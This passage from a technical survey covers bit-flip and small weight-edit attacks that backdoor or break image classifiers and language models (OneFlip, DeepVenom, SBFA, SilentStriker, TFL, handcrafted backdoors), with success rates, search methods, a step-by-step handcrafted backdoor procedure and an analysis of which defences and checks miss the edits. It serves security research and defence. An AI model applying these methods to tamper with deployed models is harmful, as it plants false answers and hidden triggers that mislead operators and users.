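| ImageNet | ViT-B-16, a vision transformer | 81.07% | 0.003 | 99.33% | 57,574 of 768,000 |

A loss of 0.01 percentage points on CIFAR-10 is one extra mistake in 10,000 test images, which is too small for an accuracy test to detect. The ResNet-18 used here is rather weak, since Dong and colleagues' version scores 95%. But Li and colleagues repeated the attack on a variant that scores 94.5% and got the same result.

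The success rates are for pairs that the attacker has already filtered, so a random eligible weight would do worse. Still, the attack depends on the flip. On CIFAR-10, the trigger alone sent 14% of images to the target class and the flip alone sent 10%, about what chance gives with ten classes. Li and colleagues also tried a well-known kind of attack that leaves the weights unchanged and optimises one disturbance to add to every image. Its success rate was 44% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet.

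The accuracy figures count only the planned flip, and not the unintended ones that cost OneFlip so much accuracy in Roy and colleagues' tests.

Earlier search methods do badly on float32 weights. Li and colleagues adapted Targeted Bit Trojan to float32 and found that it needed about 2,050 to 2,120 bit flips. This is probably because retraining gives each chosen weight a new value, and even a slightly different float32 number can differ from the old one in about half its fraction bits.

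### One bit in a quantised model

*Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (ICCV, a computer vision conference, 2025) showed that flipping one bit is also enough to backdoor a model with 8-bit weights. This was not obvious, because a flip in an 8-bit weight can't multiply it by 256. The method, SoleFlip, also picks the weight first and then generates a trigger. On CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ImageNet, the attack's success rate averaged 98.9%, and clean accuracy fell by 0.0 points on average.

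SoleFlip always flips a 0 to a 1. In an 8-bit code, such a flip can raise a weight by at most 64 steps, because turning on the top bit lowers the weight. If SoleFlip raises the weight as OneFlip does, the trigger must also produce a large activation for the attack to work.

Dong and colleagues had developed an attack that needed only one bit flip two years earlier, but it required preparing the model in advance. Their attacker controls training and produces two versions of the same quantised model. The version for release classifies everything properly, including a picture the attacker has chosen, while the other misclassifies that picture. Training adjusts the last-layer weights of both versions together, with a penalty on the number of bits that differ between them. The released model therefore places the chosen picture very close to the boundary between two classes, so flipping one bit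 makes the model misclassify it.

The attack took 1.02 to 1.18 bit flips on average and worked for at least 99.5% of the chosen pictures. On ImageNet, the flipped model's accuracy was less than half a point below the original's, but on CIFAR-10 it was 3.3 to 4.6 points below, a large drop for misclassifying one picture. Attacking four pictures at once took about six flips and lowered accuracy much further, to 76%.

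The released model contains no backdoor and behaves well, so it passes any test of behaviour, but it is unusually easy to attack. Attack methods developed by others needed up to 73 bit flips on average to make the original ResNet-18 misclassify a chosen picture, but between one and seven on the released version.

### Flips during fine-tuning

The attacks above change a model in memory, so reloading the file removes the change. *DeepVenom* (Cai, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, 2024) made the change permanent by flipping bits while the victim was still training. Many companies download a public model, replace its last layer and fine-tune it by training it a little further on their own data. In this scenario, both the public model and the data are clean.

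The attacker can't see the victim's weights, which change at every training step, but knows the public model and has a small amount of the kind of data the victim uses. Cai and colleagues therefore fine-tuned several copies of the public model and looked for a trigger and a set of bit flips that worked on all of them. They then used Rowhammer to flip those bits in the victim's model. Further training tends to erase a backdoor, so they flipped bits in several rounds.

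This took 11 to 49 flips in total. The success rate averaged 97.8% over four kinds of network and five datasets, and clean accuracy fell by 0.1 points on average. If the victim saves the fine-tuned model, the saved file contains the backdoor. *WBP*, a follow-up by Cai, Zhang and colleagues from the same group, doesn't require the attacker to know the victim's task. Its trigger causes some wrong answer rather than one the attacker chose, and it succeeded 99.3% of the time on average with as few as 11 flips.

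| Method | Bits flipped | Number format | Attack success | Points of clean accuracy lost | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive bit search (collapse) | 11 to 17 on ImageNet | 8-bit | Accuracy falls to chance | Nearly all | Weights, a batch of images |
| Targeted Bit Trojan | 84 | 8-bit | 92% | 9.6 | Weights, 128 images |
| Targeted Bit Trojan | 413 | 8-bit | 93% | 2.8 | Weights, 128 images |
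| Prepared model (one chosen input) | 1.02 to 1.18 on average | 4- and 8-bit | 99.5% to 100% | 3.3 to 4.6 on CIFAR-10, under 0.5 on ImageNet | Control of training |
| DeepVenom | 11 to 49 | Floating point | 97.8% | 0.1 | The public model, some similar data, access during fine-tuning |
| OneFlip | 1 | float32 | 99.6% | 0.06 | Weights, 1,024 images |
| SoleFlip | 1 | Quantised | 98.9% | 0.0 | Weights |

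### Defences and the answers to them

Rakin and colleagues tried to defend against progressive search by training the network to tolerate flips. They trained on two losses at once, one from the intact network and one from the same network with a bit flipped, but this didn't help. They attributed the failure to the number of bits, since a network can learn to withstand some flips, but flipping others among its 93 million bits will still do damage.

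Other defences look for a backdoor in the finished model. Neural Cleanse, a popular detector, finds the smallest pattern for each class that makes the model assign every image to that class, and flags the model if one class needs an unusually small pattern. Li and colleagues argue that people run such detectors before deployment, when a model awaiting a bit flip is still clean. This doesn't show whether a detector would recognise OneFlip after the flip. The SoleFlip paper ran Neural Cleanse on flipped models, and the patterns in its supplement look no different for the target class than for other classes. Dong and colleagues ran a different detector on 100 of their prepared models in each of eight settings. It flagged none, as they expected, because the released models contain no malicious behaviour.

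Checking the weights themselves is more promising. Abumandour and colleagues cite several of the many proposals, including HASHTAG, which detects faults with hash signatures while the model runs; RADAR, which also tries to recover the lost accuracy; and DeepNcode, which protects weights by encoding them. Li and colleagues object that such checks run only periodically, so an attacker can flip a bit between checks, and that frequent checks use up processor time and memory bandwidth.

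The first objection is weaker than it sounds because the attacker can't easily undo the flip before the next check. The flip stays in memory until something rewrites the weight, and a weak memory cell flips in only one direction. The backdoor therefore works until the next check, which finds it if it reads the live copy. Hashing the last layer also takes little time. In ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, that layer takes up 20 kilobytes, which a processor can hash in well under a millisecond. Hashing only that layer would catch OneFlip, but not ProFlip or progressive search, which can change other layers. Error-correcting memory also helps, but some groups of flips get past it, so *BARE-AI* (2026) proposes detecting them with hardware performance monitors.

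Retraining the deployed model makes the attacker's knowledge of its weights out of date. Li and colleagues fine-tuned their models for up to five passes through the training data, then attacked again, also trying the other exponent bits of each chosen weight. The average success rate dropped to 13% on CIFAR-10 and to 5% or less on the other datasets. The best pair still reached 99% or more on every dataset, and they conclude that the threat remains. But an attacker who can't see the new weights doesn't know which pair is best and would have to try pairs on the live model, where each failed flip damages the model further, so the average is probably closer to what a defender would face. Dong and colleagues also found that fine-tuning gave partial protection. The original flip still worked in 21% to 51% of cases, and the remaining models were still easier to attack than normal ones.

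Retraining produces a different model, which must be approved again before anyone can show that the running model is the approved one.

Rakin and colleagues also tried their trojan on a network without the usual last layer of weights. The attack succeeded 99% of the time, but clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 77%, a drop the victim would notice. Li and colleagues concede that filtering out suspicious inputs may be a problem for OneFlip. They suggest borrowing stealthier triggers from other work, but do not test the combination.

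### The trace in the weights

Compared with the approved weights, these edits look like this:

| Edit | Weights that differ | How far each moved |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive bit search | At most one per flip, so 11 to 17 on ImageNet | Up to 128 steps |
| Targeted Bit Trojan | 24 to 188 for the larger attacks, all in one row of the last layer | Anywhere in the 8-bit range |
| Prepared model | Usually 1, in the last layer | Up to 128 steps |
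| OneFlip | 1, in the last layer | 0.5 to 2 |
| SoleFlip | 1 | Up to 64 steps upwards or 128 downwards |
| DeepVenom | Practically all, because the victim trained them | Mostly the small distances of ordinary training |

The number of flipped bits is a poor measure of how far a weight has moved. In the usual 8-bit code, 0 is 00000000 and −1 is 11111111, so moving a weight one step from 0 to −1 takes eight flips. OneFlip moves a weight from 0.375 to 1.5 with a single flip. A comparison should therefore count the changed weights and measure how far each one moved.

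OneFlip chooses weights so that the flipped value always lies between 1 and 2, which means the weight moves by at least 0.5 (from 0.5 to 1). Rounding doesn't move a float32 weight that far, so a weight-by-weight comparison would find the change even with a generous tolerance, although a norm over the whole model could miss it. The change may even be detectable without a reference model. Li and colleagues say that trained weights mostly lie between −1 and 1, so the flipped one will often be among the largest in its layer. The flip is harder to detect from activations, because on ordinary inputs it shifts one class's score by something like 0.1, and the large shift comes only with the trigger.

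A comparison of quantised models also has to cover the scales that turn stored codes into weights. *Your Scale Factors Are My Weapon* describes a backdoor attack on vision transformers that flips bits in the scales, so the weights the model uses can change even when every stored code matches.

For the prepared model, the number of changed bits depends on the choice of reference. The flipped model differs from the released file in about one bit. Dong and colleagues' flipped 8-bit VGG-16 for CIFAR-10 differed in about twelve bits from the original model the attacker started from, but all but about one of those changes were already in the file that the victim received and might have approved.

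With DeepVenom, no untampered copy of the fine-tuned model ever exists to compare against, and most of the difference between it and the public model comes from legitimate training. To find the flips, someone would have to repeat the training from the same starting point with the same data and see where the weights differ.

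## Edits of a few bits in language models

Flipping a few bits can do serious damage to a language model, even though language models can be far larger than the ResNet-18 that Rakin and colleagues broke with 13 flips. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has about 700 times as many weights. In an early experiment, Almalky and colleagues flipped 500 bits in a small language model, all of them sign bits, and it still judged the tone of short texts correctly 94% of the time. Later searches that allowed other bits did far more damage with far fewer flips. The effects range from gibberish, which any user would notice, to a wrong answer to one particular question.

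### Collapse from one flip

Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025), in *SBFA*, looked for a single bit whose flip ruins a language model. Like the attackers of image classifiers they start from the gradient, but they rank each weight by

score = |gradient| × largest allowed change

A change is allowed only if the new value stays within the layer's existing range of weights. For example, a layer's weights might run from −1 to 1 and include a float16 weight of 0.5. Flipping that weight's top exponent bit would give 32,768, which is far out of range. Flipping its last fraction bit gives about 0.5005. Flipping its sign bit gives −0.5, the largest change an allowed single-bit flip can make to this weight.

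Scoring billions of weights this way would take too long, so the search skips most of them. No allowed change can exceed the distance between a layer's smallest and largest weights. The search goes through each layer from the largest gradient to the smallest, and once the gradient times that distance drops below the hundredth-best score so far, it skips the rest of the layer. For Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, this reduced the number of scores to compute from 14.8 billion to 15,569. Guo and colleagues then flipped each of the best 100 candidates in turn, tested the model on 100 questions, and kept the most damaging flip. The whole search took 18 minutes on one GPU.

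The seven attacked models had 1.7 to 14.8 billion weights and came from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. In bfloat16, flipping one bit reduced every model's accuracy to 0% on both MMLU, a four-way multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and SST-2, which asks whether a text is positive or negative. Guessing would score 25% and 50%, so the models had probably stopped giving valid answers. The damage carried over to other tasks. For example, a flip chosen on MMLU also reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 62% to 0% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

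In 8-bit models, flipping one bit in a quantised weight was enough in 11 of 14 tests, and in all 14 when Guo and colleagues could also target the biases and normalisation weights, which the software leaves in floating point. These are the best of three runs, but luck can't explain a fall from about 70% to zero.

Models also have many such bits. In bfloat16, between 7 and 62 of the 100 candidate bits could each push a model's accuracy below guessing when flipped. Many of Llama's were in a single matrix near the input, but Guo and colleagues still found 18 when they excluded that matrix. The larger Qwen model was not safer than the smaller one, with 40 of these bits on MMLU at 14 billion weights and 15 at 4 billion.

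Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, make a broader claim about single flips. Working with .gguf files, a format that packs a whole quantised model into one file, they report that flipping one bit made models state false facts, reason badly or produce hostile text, and that accuracy fell from 73.5% to 0%. Their evidence that one flip can be enough is weaker than that in *SBFA*. In the main experiment each group of test bits "underwent 500-bit flip units", which makes it unclear whether the scores come from single flips. According to the text, flips in the output layer were also the most likely to weaken reasoning, at 68.3%, but the table lists that number under a different kind of layer and gives 53.7% for the output layer.

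Yan and colleagues found that bit flips in a file's header or metadata stopped the model from running, so those flips would not help an attacker who wants to stay hidden. Flips that cause a collapse would not help either, because users would complain within minutes.

### Fluent text, wrong answers

Earlier searches, such as the 2024 attack GenBFA, made models produce strings of code fragments and symbols. In *SilentStriker*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tried to make a model give wrong answers in readable sentences. These aims conflict if the attacker simply raises the model's error. Researchers measure fluency by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step. Perplexity is the exponential of the usual error measure, so raising the error also raises perplexity.

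Xu and colleagues got around this by penalising only the informative words. They asked the intact model two simple questions and took its answers. For the question about the world's tallest mountain, the informative words include "Everest", "Nepal" and "Himalayas". If *K* is the set of these tokens and *p* the probability the model gives a token at each position, the attacker minimises

(sum of *p* over all positions and all tokens in *K*)² + perplexity

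Lowering the first term steers the model away from the right words, and lowering the second, the perplexity term, keeps the grammar intact. Both are necessary. Without the perplexity term, accuracy fell to zero but the text became unreadable, and without the first term, accuracy hardly changed.

The search is progressive bit search with ten flips per round. In each matrix it tries the ten weights with the largest gradients, flipping the bit that changes each value most, and it keeps only the flips from the matrix that gives the best result. Five rounds make 50 flips, the number Xu and colleagues used for 8-bit models:

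| Model (8-bit, 50 flips) | GSM8K before and after | TriviaQA before and after | Perplexity before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 72.3%, 12.3% | 66.2%, 10.8% | 24.7, 74.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.7%, 7.6% | 74.8%, 12.6% | 19.5, 60.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.0%, 8.7% | 70.9%, 8.9% | 23.9, 52.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 83.2%, 0.0% | 74.7%, 4.4% | 28.1, 114.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 94.7%, 9.1% | 78.5%, 6.2% | 11.0, 65.7 |

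TriviaQA tests general knowledge. Models with 4-bit weights did about as badly after 100 flips. The choice of bit mattered in 4-bit models, because always flipping the top bit had no visible effect even after 500 flips.

It is less clear how well the text hides the damage. A rise in perplexity from 20 to 60 is small compared with GenBFA, which pushed it above 300,000. But Xu and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate the text from 0 to 100, telling it to be "as generous as possible" and to ignore whether the text was correct, logical or coherent. Text that might "even be meaningless" could earn 60 to 80, and the damaged models scored between 51 and 76. In the examples, one answer sounds plausible (the tallest mountain is Mauna Kea), while another, to a question about the boiling point of water, expresses hope for "something like 0.7C or 1.2C". Somebody who uses the model for real work would soon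 notice a problem, though they might blame the model's quality instead of an attack.

In the 8-bit models, every flip changes the top bit, so each of the 50 weights moves by 128 quantisation steps. Suppose a model has eight billion weights and a step of 0.004, as in the earlier example. The 50 flips have a Euclidean norm of about 3.6, while the rounding error from quantising the model has a norm of about 103. The flips therefore raise the total difference from the original weights by less than 0.1%, and a check on the norm of the whole model would miss them. But rounding moves a weight by at most half a step, or 0.002, and each flip moves one by 0.512, so a limit on the largest single change would catch every flip.

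Xu and colleagues argue that comparing hashes of billions of weights takes too many resources on small devices. That seems overstated for most machines. A modern processor core can hash a gigabyte or more per second, so hashing an 8-gigabyte model takes several seconds, and an operator could repeat the check every few minutes with little overhead.

### A chosen answer to a chosen question

In *TFL*, the same three researchers who wrote *SBFA* searched for bit flips that would make a model give specific answers to two questions. The target answers were "William Henry Harrison" (or "John Adams", depending on the model) for the first president of the United States and "Mount Chimborazo" for the world's highest mountain.

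To raise the probability of the words in the false answer, the search uses the same score and range limit as *SBFA* to find 100 candidate flips. It then reranks them, weighing how much each helps the false answer against how much it hurts accuracy on MMLU or, for one model, predictions of Wikipedia text. Without this second ranking, searching all the layers of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B broke the model and never produced the false answers. On Llama-3.1-8B, searching all the layers broke the model even with the second ranking, reducing its GSM8K score to 0%. Finding each flip took six to eight minutes.

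In the main experiment, the researchers flipped bits only in the last layer. This layer has one row of weights per token, as an image classifier's last layer has one row per class. Raising a weight in the row for "John" makes "John" more likely wherever the matching activation is high. The model then tends to complete the name by itself.

The attack succeeded on all three models, in both 8-bit and bfloat16 formats, with 3 to 14 flips. The researchers give accuracy after the flips but not before. Xu and colleagues measured the same models on the same tests, so the table takes its "before" scores from them:

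| Model (8-bit) | Flips | TriviaQA before and after | GSM8K before and after | DROP (reading comprehension) before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13 | 75%, 36% | 66%, 65% | 49%, 56% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4 | 71%, 48% | 76%, 81% | 68%, 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 7 | 75%, 52% | 83%, 65% | 65%, 62% |

The two groups evidently tested somewhat differently, because flipping bits is unlikely to improve reading comprehension by seven or eight points. TriviaQA scores still fall by 23 to 39 points on every model, much more than that mismatch, probably because many trivia answers are names and the flips make certain names more likely everywhere. An operator who reran a general-knowledge test on the live model would therefore see the damage, even though maths and reading scores might look normal.

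The attack needs far fewer bit flips when the false answer is one the model is already somewhat likely to give, which limits what an attacker can plant with only a few flips. On Qwen3-8B, "William Henry Harrison" took one flip, while "Sakiko", a Japanese given name unrelated to the question, took eight. Forcing two unrelated names at once took 32 flips and lowered the reading score from about 76% to 52%.

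Protecting the last layer didn't stop the attack, but it raised the number of bit flips needed on Qwen3-8B from 4 to 17 in 8-bit form and from 3 to 5 in bfloat16.

It is less clear how well this works on real hardware. The researchers describe Rowhammer tests on a DDR4 module and on a machine with 8 gigabytes of DDR3 memory, where they found 5.5 million cells that would flip. That machine could have held only part of an eight-billion-weight model alongside an operating system, and the results don't separate real flips from simulated ones. The position of the flips also matters. In bfloat16, the row for one token in Llama's last layer fills two memory pages, and Tol and colleagues found that an attacker can count on only one chosen flip per page. If several of the 14 flips fall in the same row, most memory could not produce them.

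Researchers have also reported that flipping a few bits can weaken a language model's refusals of harmful requests.

### What accuracy misses

Guo and colleagues had looked for the most damaging flip. Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) studied typical damaging flips in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*. They used five search methods, each of which picked 64 bits in each of three language models. They flipped those bits one at a time, rounding the affected matrix to 8 bits before each flip and restoring the weights after each test.

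They then repeated the flips in vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures and often reuse a public language model as their core. They flipped the bit at the same position in the same matrix, with no new search. The table counts the bits, out of 64, that cost a model at least half its accuracy:

| Search method | Llama-2-7B | Vision models built on it | Gemma-2-2B | Vision models built on it | Mistral-7B | Vision models built on it |
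|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenBFA's search | 1 | 64 | 0 | 0 | 62 | 62 to 63 |
| Progressive bit search | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 to 6 | 44 | 33 to 46 |
| Sign flips, no data | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sign flips, variant | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 9 to 12 |
| Gray-box search | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Nearly all the flips in the first row that destroyed the vision models built on Llama-2 also ruined Llama-2 itself, although the row makes it look resistant. For 61 of those 64 bits, perplexity on ordinary text rose from 8.4 to above 1,000. For 60 of them, the model's preferred answer to a multiple-choice question was something other than A, B, C or D at least nine times in ten, often a line break or a blank. The accuracy score must have compared only the four letters, so a ruined model still got about a quarter of the questions right. The intact Llama-2 scored 47.1%, so dropping to 25% is a relative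 loss of 47%, just short of half. Accuracy on the questions about pictures can fall further because the model writes its own answer.

Milder damage may also lower accuracy only slightly. For at least 14 of the bits that progressive search picked in Llama-2, the model gave the same answer, usually "A", to more than half of the questions while losing less than a tenth of its accuracy. Wang and colleagues don't report how often the unmodified model gave its most common answer, so part of the bias may have been there already. In Mistral, at least 31 bits halved accuracy with no single answer dominating. Someone testing a live model would do better to record perplexity and how often each answer appears, as well as accuracy. Both extra measurements take little compute, and counting answers doesn't require an answer key.

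Gemma-2 was the hardest to damage. Guo and colleagues also found Gemma-3 hard to damage when they could flip bits only in 8-bit weights, although one flip was enough in bfloat16. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models differ in how many unusually large activations they produce, but haven't tested this. Wang and colleagues also left out the last layer, which *TFL* mainly targeted, and simulated every flip.

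### Attackers who lack the weights

Most of these attackers have white-box access, meaning they have the victim's weights and can compute gradients. The subtitle of *Invisible Hands*, a 2025 paper by Almalky and colleagues, describes a gray-box attack, which needs only partial knowledge of the model and no gradients, data or weights. According to Wang and colleagues, the attack uses unusually large activations to find vulnerable weights. This makes sense because a weight with a huge input is a good target whatever its value.

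In the single-flip tests, 186 of the 192 bits this method chose across the three models reduced accuracy by less than a tenth, and only two reduced it by half or more. The test may be unfair to the method, which its designers built to flip several bits together, but it suggests that the attacker is less effective without the missing information.

The vision-model results are more worrying for a defender because an attacker needs no access to a private model's weights if the owner built it on a public model. Fine-tuning changes the values of the weights but not their positions, so the attacker can run the search on the public copy. Keeping a fine-tuned version secret is therefore not a reliable defence. The defender can run the same search and guard the bits it finds, but this protection is limited. Guo and colleagues found 18 new critical bits in Llama after excluding the worst matrix, so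 it is safer to check all the weights.

### The Eclypsium demonstration

In October 2026, CNN reported on this kind of attack in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026). The research came from Eclypsium, a company that sells hardware and firmware security. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes the work as a demonstration with NVIDIA of how a compromised machine could affect a model's reasoning without traditional security tools detecting it.

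The researchers changed a model's weights remotely. In one test, the model then gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In another, it advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking care at once. According to a Taiwanese news report, *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), Eclypsium says that the attack takes less than a minute, that users notice nothing, and that hardware from other makers is also vulnerable. Two independent hardware security experts endorsed the findings. NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block them.

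The study provides little information on how few bits an attacker needs. Geller (2026) warns in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* that compromising any one of many hardware components could let an attacker change weights. An attacker with that access can probably write any values, as in the page-table attacks on graphics cards, without relying on weak memory cells. NVIDIA's reply suggests that the change happens in memory, in which case a hash of the file on disk would still match.

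### Hidden triggers

*TFL* plants wrong answers to particular questions. A hidden trigger would be more flexible because it could work in any prompt. Wang and colleagues, *SBFA*, *SilentStriker* and *TFL* did not test hidden triggers, so they offer only indirect evidence that a few bit flips could plant one.

The main reason to expect that a few bit flips can change a language model's behavior is that its last layer works like that of an image classifier, where OneFlip needed one flip. An attacker could try the same approach with a token in place of the target class. *TFL* shows that a few flips in this layer can change specific answers.

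But OneFlip builds its trigger by adjusting pixels a little at a time. In text, an attacker can only swap whole tokens, so it is harder to find a phrase that activates one neuron and no others. *TFL* also did far more collateral damage than the best image backdoors. It lowered TriviaQA scores by more than 20 points, whereas OneFlip lowered clean accuracy by 0.06 points on average. An attacker would have to close most of that gap for a backdoor to pass an ordinary test.

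Vision-language models may be an easier target because they accept pictures, so an attacker could adjust a trigger's pixels as OneFlip does. Wang and colleagues showed that bit flips chosen on a language model still do damage inside vision-language models, but they tested only general damage, without triggers in the pictures.

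## Small edits spread over many weights

When many weights each move slightly in a direction chosen for one input, their effects on that input add up, as in the earlier sum of 4,096 products. On other inputs the effects largely cancel, so an attacker can use such an edit to plant a backdoor. Suppose the sum is one output score in a language model's last layer, and the incoming activations are all about 1 in size, half of them negative. The attacker runs the model on the trigger, then raises each weight in that score's row by 0.001 if its activation was positive and lowers it by 0.001 if negative.

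On the trigger, each of the 4,096 changes raises the score by 0.001, for a total of about 4.1. On an unrelated input their effects mostly cancel, and the score typically shifts by 0.06. If the trained weights have a standard deviation of 0.02, the norm of the row is 0.02 × √4,096 = 1.28. The norm of the edit is 0.064, which is 5% of that.

### The advantage of width

The same calculation works for any number of inputs *n*, which is the width of the layer. If each weight moves by ε, and the activations on the trigger are x₁ to xₙ, then

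change on the trigger = ε(|x₁| + … + |xₙ|) ≈ εn

An unrelated input has its own activations, whose signs agree with the attacker's pattern about half the time. The change is then a sum of *n* terms with random signs, and such a sum typically grows with the square root of *n*:

typical change on an unrelated input ≈ ε√n

The trigger therefore has √n times as much effect as an ordinary input. That is about 23 times for a layer with 512 inputs, 64 times for one with 4,096 and 128 times for one with 16,384. In the example, the largest shift would be about 0.3 even among a million unrelated inputs.

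A smaller edit is also enough in a wider layer. An ordinary score is a sum of *n* terms, so if the weights have standard deviation σ, a typical score is about σ√n. The trigger shifts the score by (ε/σ)√n times that amount. With 4,096 inputs, an edit of 5% of σ shifts it by 3.2 typical scores. With 64 inputs, as in the last layer of ResNet-20, the same edit shifts it by 0.4, and an attacker would need an edit of 40% of σ to reach 3.2.

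Quantising the edited row doesn't remove the effect. With a step of 0.004, a change of 0.001 moves about a quarter of the weights across a rounding boundary, and each of those shifts by a whole step, so the score on the trigger still rises by about 4.1.

The square-root rule fails when ordinary inputs resemble the trigger. Many image classifiers set negative activations to zero, so the attacker's signs are nearly all positive and the edit raises the score on every image. The attacker can avoid this by subtracting the average activations on ordinary inputs from the trigger's activations and using the signs of the difference. Some overlap usually remains. If ordinary inputs share a tenth of the trigger's pattern, the edit shifts their scores by about 0.41 instead of 0.06, and the factor of 64 shrinks to 10.

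A few very large activations also weaken the rule. If one of the 4,096 activations is about 100 on every input, the typical change on ordinary inputs doubles to 0.12. The attacker can avoid this by not changing the weight that multiplies that activation.

### Training under a limit

In practice an attacker can let training find the edit, and spread it over all the layers. Garg, Goel and Kumar (2020), in *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?*, did this with a cap on how far any weight could move. They started from a trained model and added a second copy of each training example, with the trigger inserted and the attacker's label attached. Training then minimised

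error against the attacker's label on triggered inputs + λ × disagreement with the original model on clean inputs

where λ sets how much the attacker cares about normal behaviour. After each training step, they moved any weight that had strayed more than ε from its original value back to that limit.

The test used CIFAR-10 and a black 5-by-5-pixel patch meant to make the network output "dog". The original ResNet-20 scored 91.5% and the original ResNet-56 93.3%.

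| Limit per weight | ResNet-20: clean accuracy | Attack success | Relative norm | ResNet-56: clean accuracy | Attack success | Relative norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 86.8% | 18.1% | 1.8% | 89.3% | 75.4% | 2.9% |
| 0.005 | 87.3% | 90.6% | 4.2% | 92.0% | 99.9% | 5.7% |
| 0.01 | 89.8% | 99.8% | 6.9% | 92.2% | 99.99% | 9.5% |
| None | 90.2% | 99.98% | 9.1% | 92.9% | 99.99% | 13.0% |

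A tighter limit reduces the accuracy the attacker can achieve. At a limit of 0.002, the backdoor barely works in ResNet-20 and the network loses nearly five points of accuracy, a drop that would show up on any test set. The deeper network, which has more weights to spread the edit over, does better under every limit.

Garg and colleagues also attacked two small text classifiers, using the word "trigger" at the start of a sentence as the trigger. With a limit of 0.01, the attack succeeded 92% to 100% of the time on three datasets. The change in clean accuracy ranged from a gain of half a point to a loss of four points. The relative norm was about 0.5% for one classifier and 2.3% to 2.4% for the other. These norms may understate the size of the edits. The largest weight in both models works out to about 3, which suggests that the total includes their pre-trained word vectors, and including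 so many extra numbers makes any edit look smaller.

Garg and colleagues argue that rounding errors could hide such an edit, but this depends on how coarse the rounding is. Converting float32 to bfloat16 changes a model's weights by about 0.15%, far less than the 5.7% change from the ResNet-56 edit. Rounding to 8 bits with a step of 0.004 changes weights of typical size 0.02 by about 6%, enough to hide the edit from a check that measures only the norm.

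### Backdoors built by hand

In their 2022 conference paper *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin point out that a victim can remove small trained perturbations by fine-tuning the model or adding random noise to its weights, but that very large changes stand out among the other weights. The researchers tried to avoid both problems by choosing the changes one at a time.

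Their method relies on neurons that a trained network hardly uses. The attacker turns some of these into detectors for the trigger and connects them to the target class. In an image network, the early layers consist of filters, small grids of weights that slide across the picture and respond to one pattern. The final layers are fully connected, which means each neuron receives every activation from the layer before. The procedure is:

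1. Switch off each filter in turn and note which ones the network can do without. Switching off any one of about 90% of them costs less than five points of accuracy.
2. Replace one to three of these filters in the first layer with a copy of the trigger pattern, keeping the new weights below the layer's largest.
3. Run clean and triggered images through the changed layer, and use the average difference between them as the pattern for the next layer's filter. Continue to the last layer of filters.
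4. In the fully connected layers, silence each neuron in turn on about 100 images and keep those that make no difference to accuracy.
5. Choose the 3% to 10% of neurons whose activations differ most between clean and triggered images. Increase their incoming weights, changing signs where necessary, until the two sets of activations overlap by less than 1%.
6. Adjust the biases so that these neurons output about zero on clean images.
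7. Increase the weights that connect these neurons to the target class.

In deeper networks, the attacker skips the filters and adjusts the trigger's pixels until it produces a strong response partway through the network.

Step 6 protects the backdoor against fine-tuning. Training changes a weight only if its neuron affects the answer. A neuron that outputs zero on every clean image has no effect, so the weights into and out of it stay as the attacker set them.

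The procedure needs 50 to 250 images and no training. It takes a few minutes for simple networks and about an hour for the largest one Hong and colleagues tried. They tested four kinds of network on four datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN, CIFAR-10 and PubFigs (faces of public figures).

| Network | Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MNIST | 97% | 94% to 95% | 100% |
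| Fully connected | SVHN | 81% | 80% to 81% | 96% to 100% |
| Convolutional (mostly filters) | SVHN | 89% | 86% to 88% | 99% to 100% |
| Convolutional | CIFAR-10 | 92% | 91% | 96% to 100% |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 92% | 92% | 100% |
| Inception-ResNet-V1 | PubFigs | 98% | 99% | 99% |

The ranges cover different trigger patterns. Hong and colleagues counted weights by neuron and filter and did not give a norm for the edits.

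They then tried several defences on the edited models. Neural Cleanse, which searches for an unusually small trigger, flagged the MNIST networks only 10% of the time when the trigger was larger than 12 by 12 pixels. It never flagged them when the attacker used an 8-by-8 trigger and settled for a 93% success rate. But MNIST pictures are 28 pixels square, so a 12-by-12 patch covers 18% of the picture and a person would see it at once. The result shows a weakness in the detector's assumption that triggers are small, which matters most when nobody looks at the inputs.

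Five passes of fine-tuning left the attack success rate between 88% and 100%. Fine-pruning, which removes the filters that respond least to clean images and then retrains, left it between 81% and 96%. On SVHN, the handcrafted backdoors survived fine-pruning better than ordinary backdoors, which attackers plant by training on mislabelled examples. On CIFAR-10 they did worse, at 81% to 90% against 93% to 98%. Adding random noise to the weights or clipping them to a fixed range left the handcrafted backdoors more than 98% effective, and a statistical search for outlying weights had difficulty identifying the edited models.

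All of these defences examine the suspect model alone. Somebody who also holds the original weights would see the replaced filters immediately.

### Replacing a narrow strip

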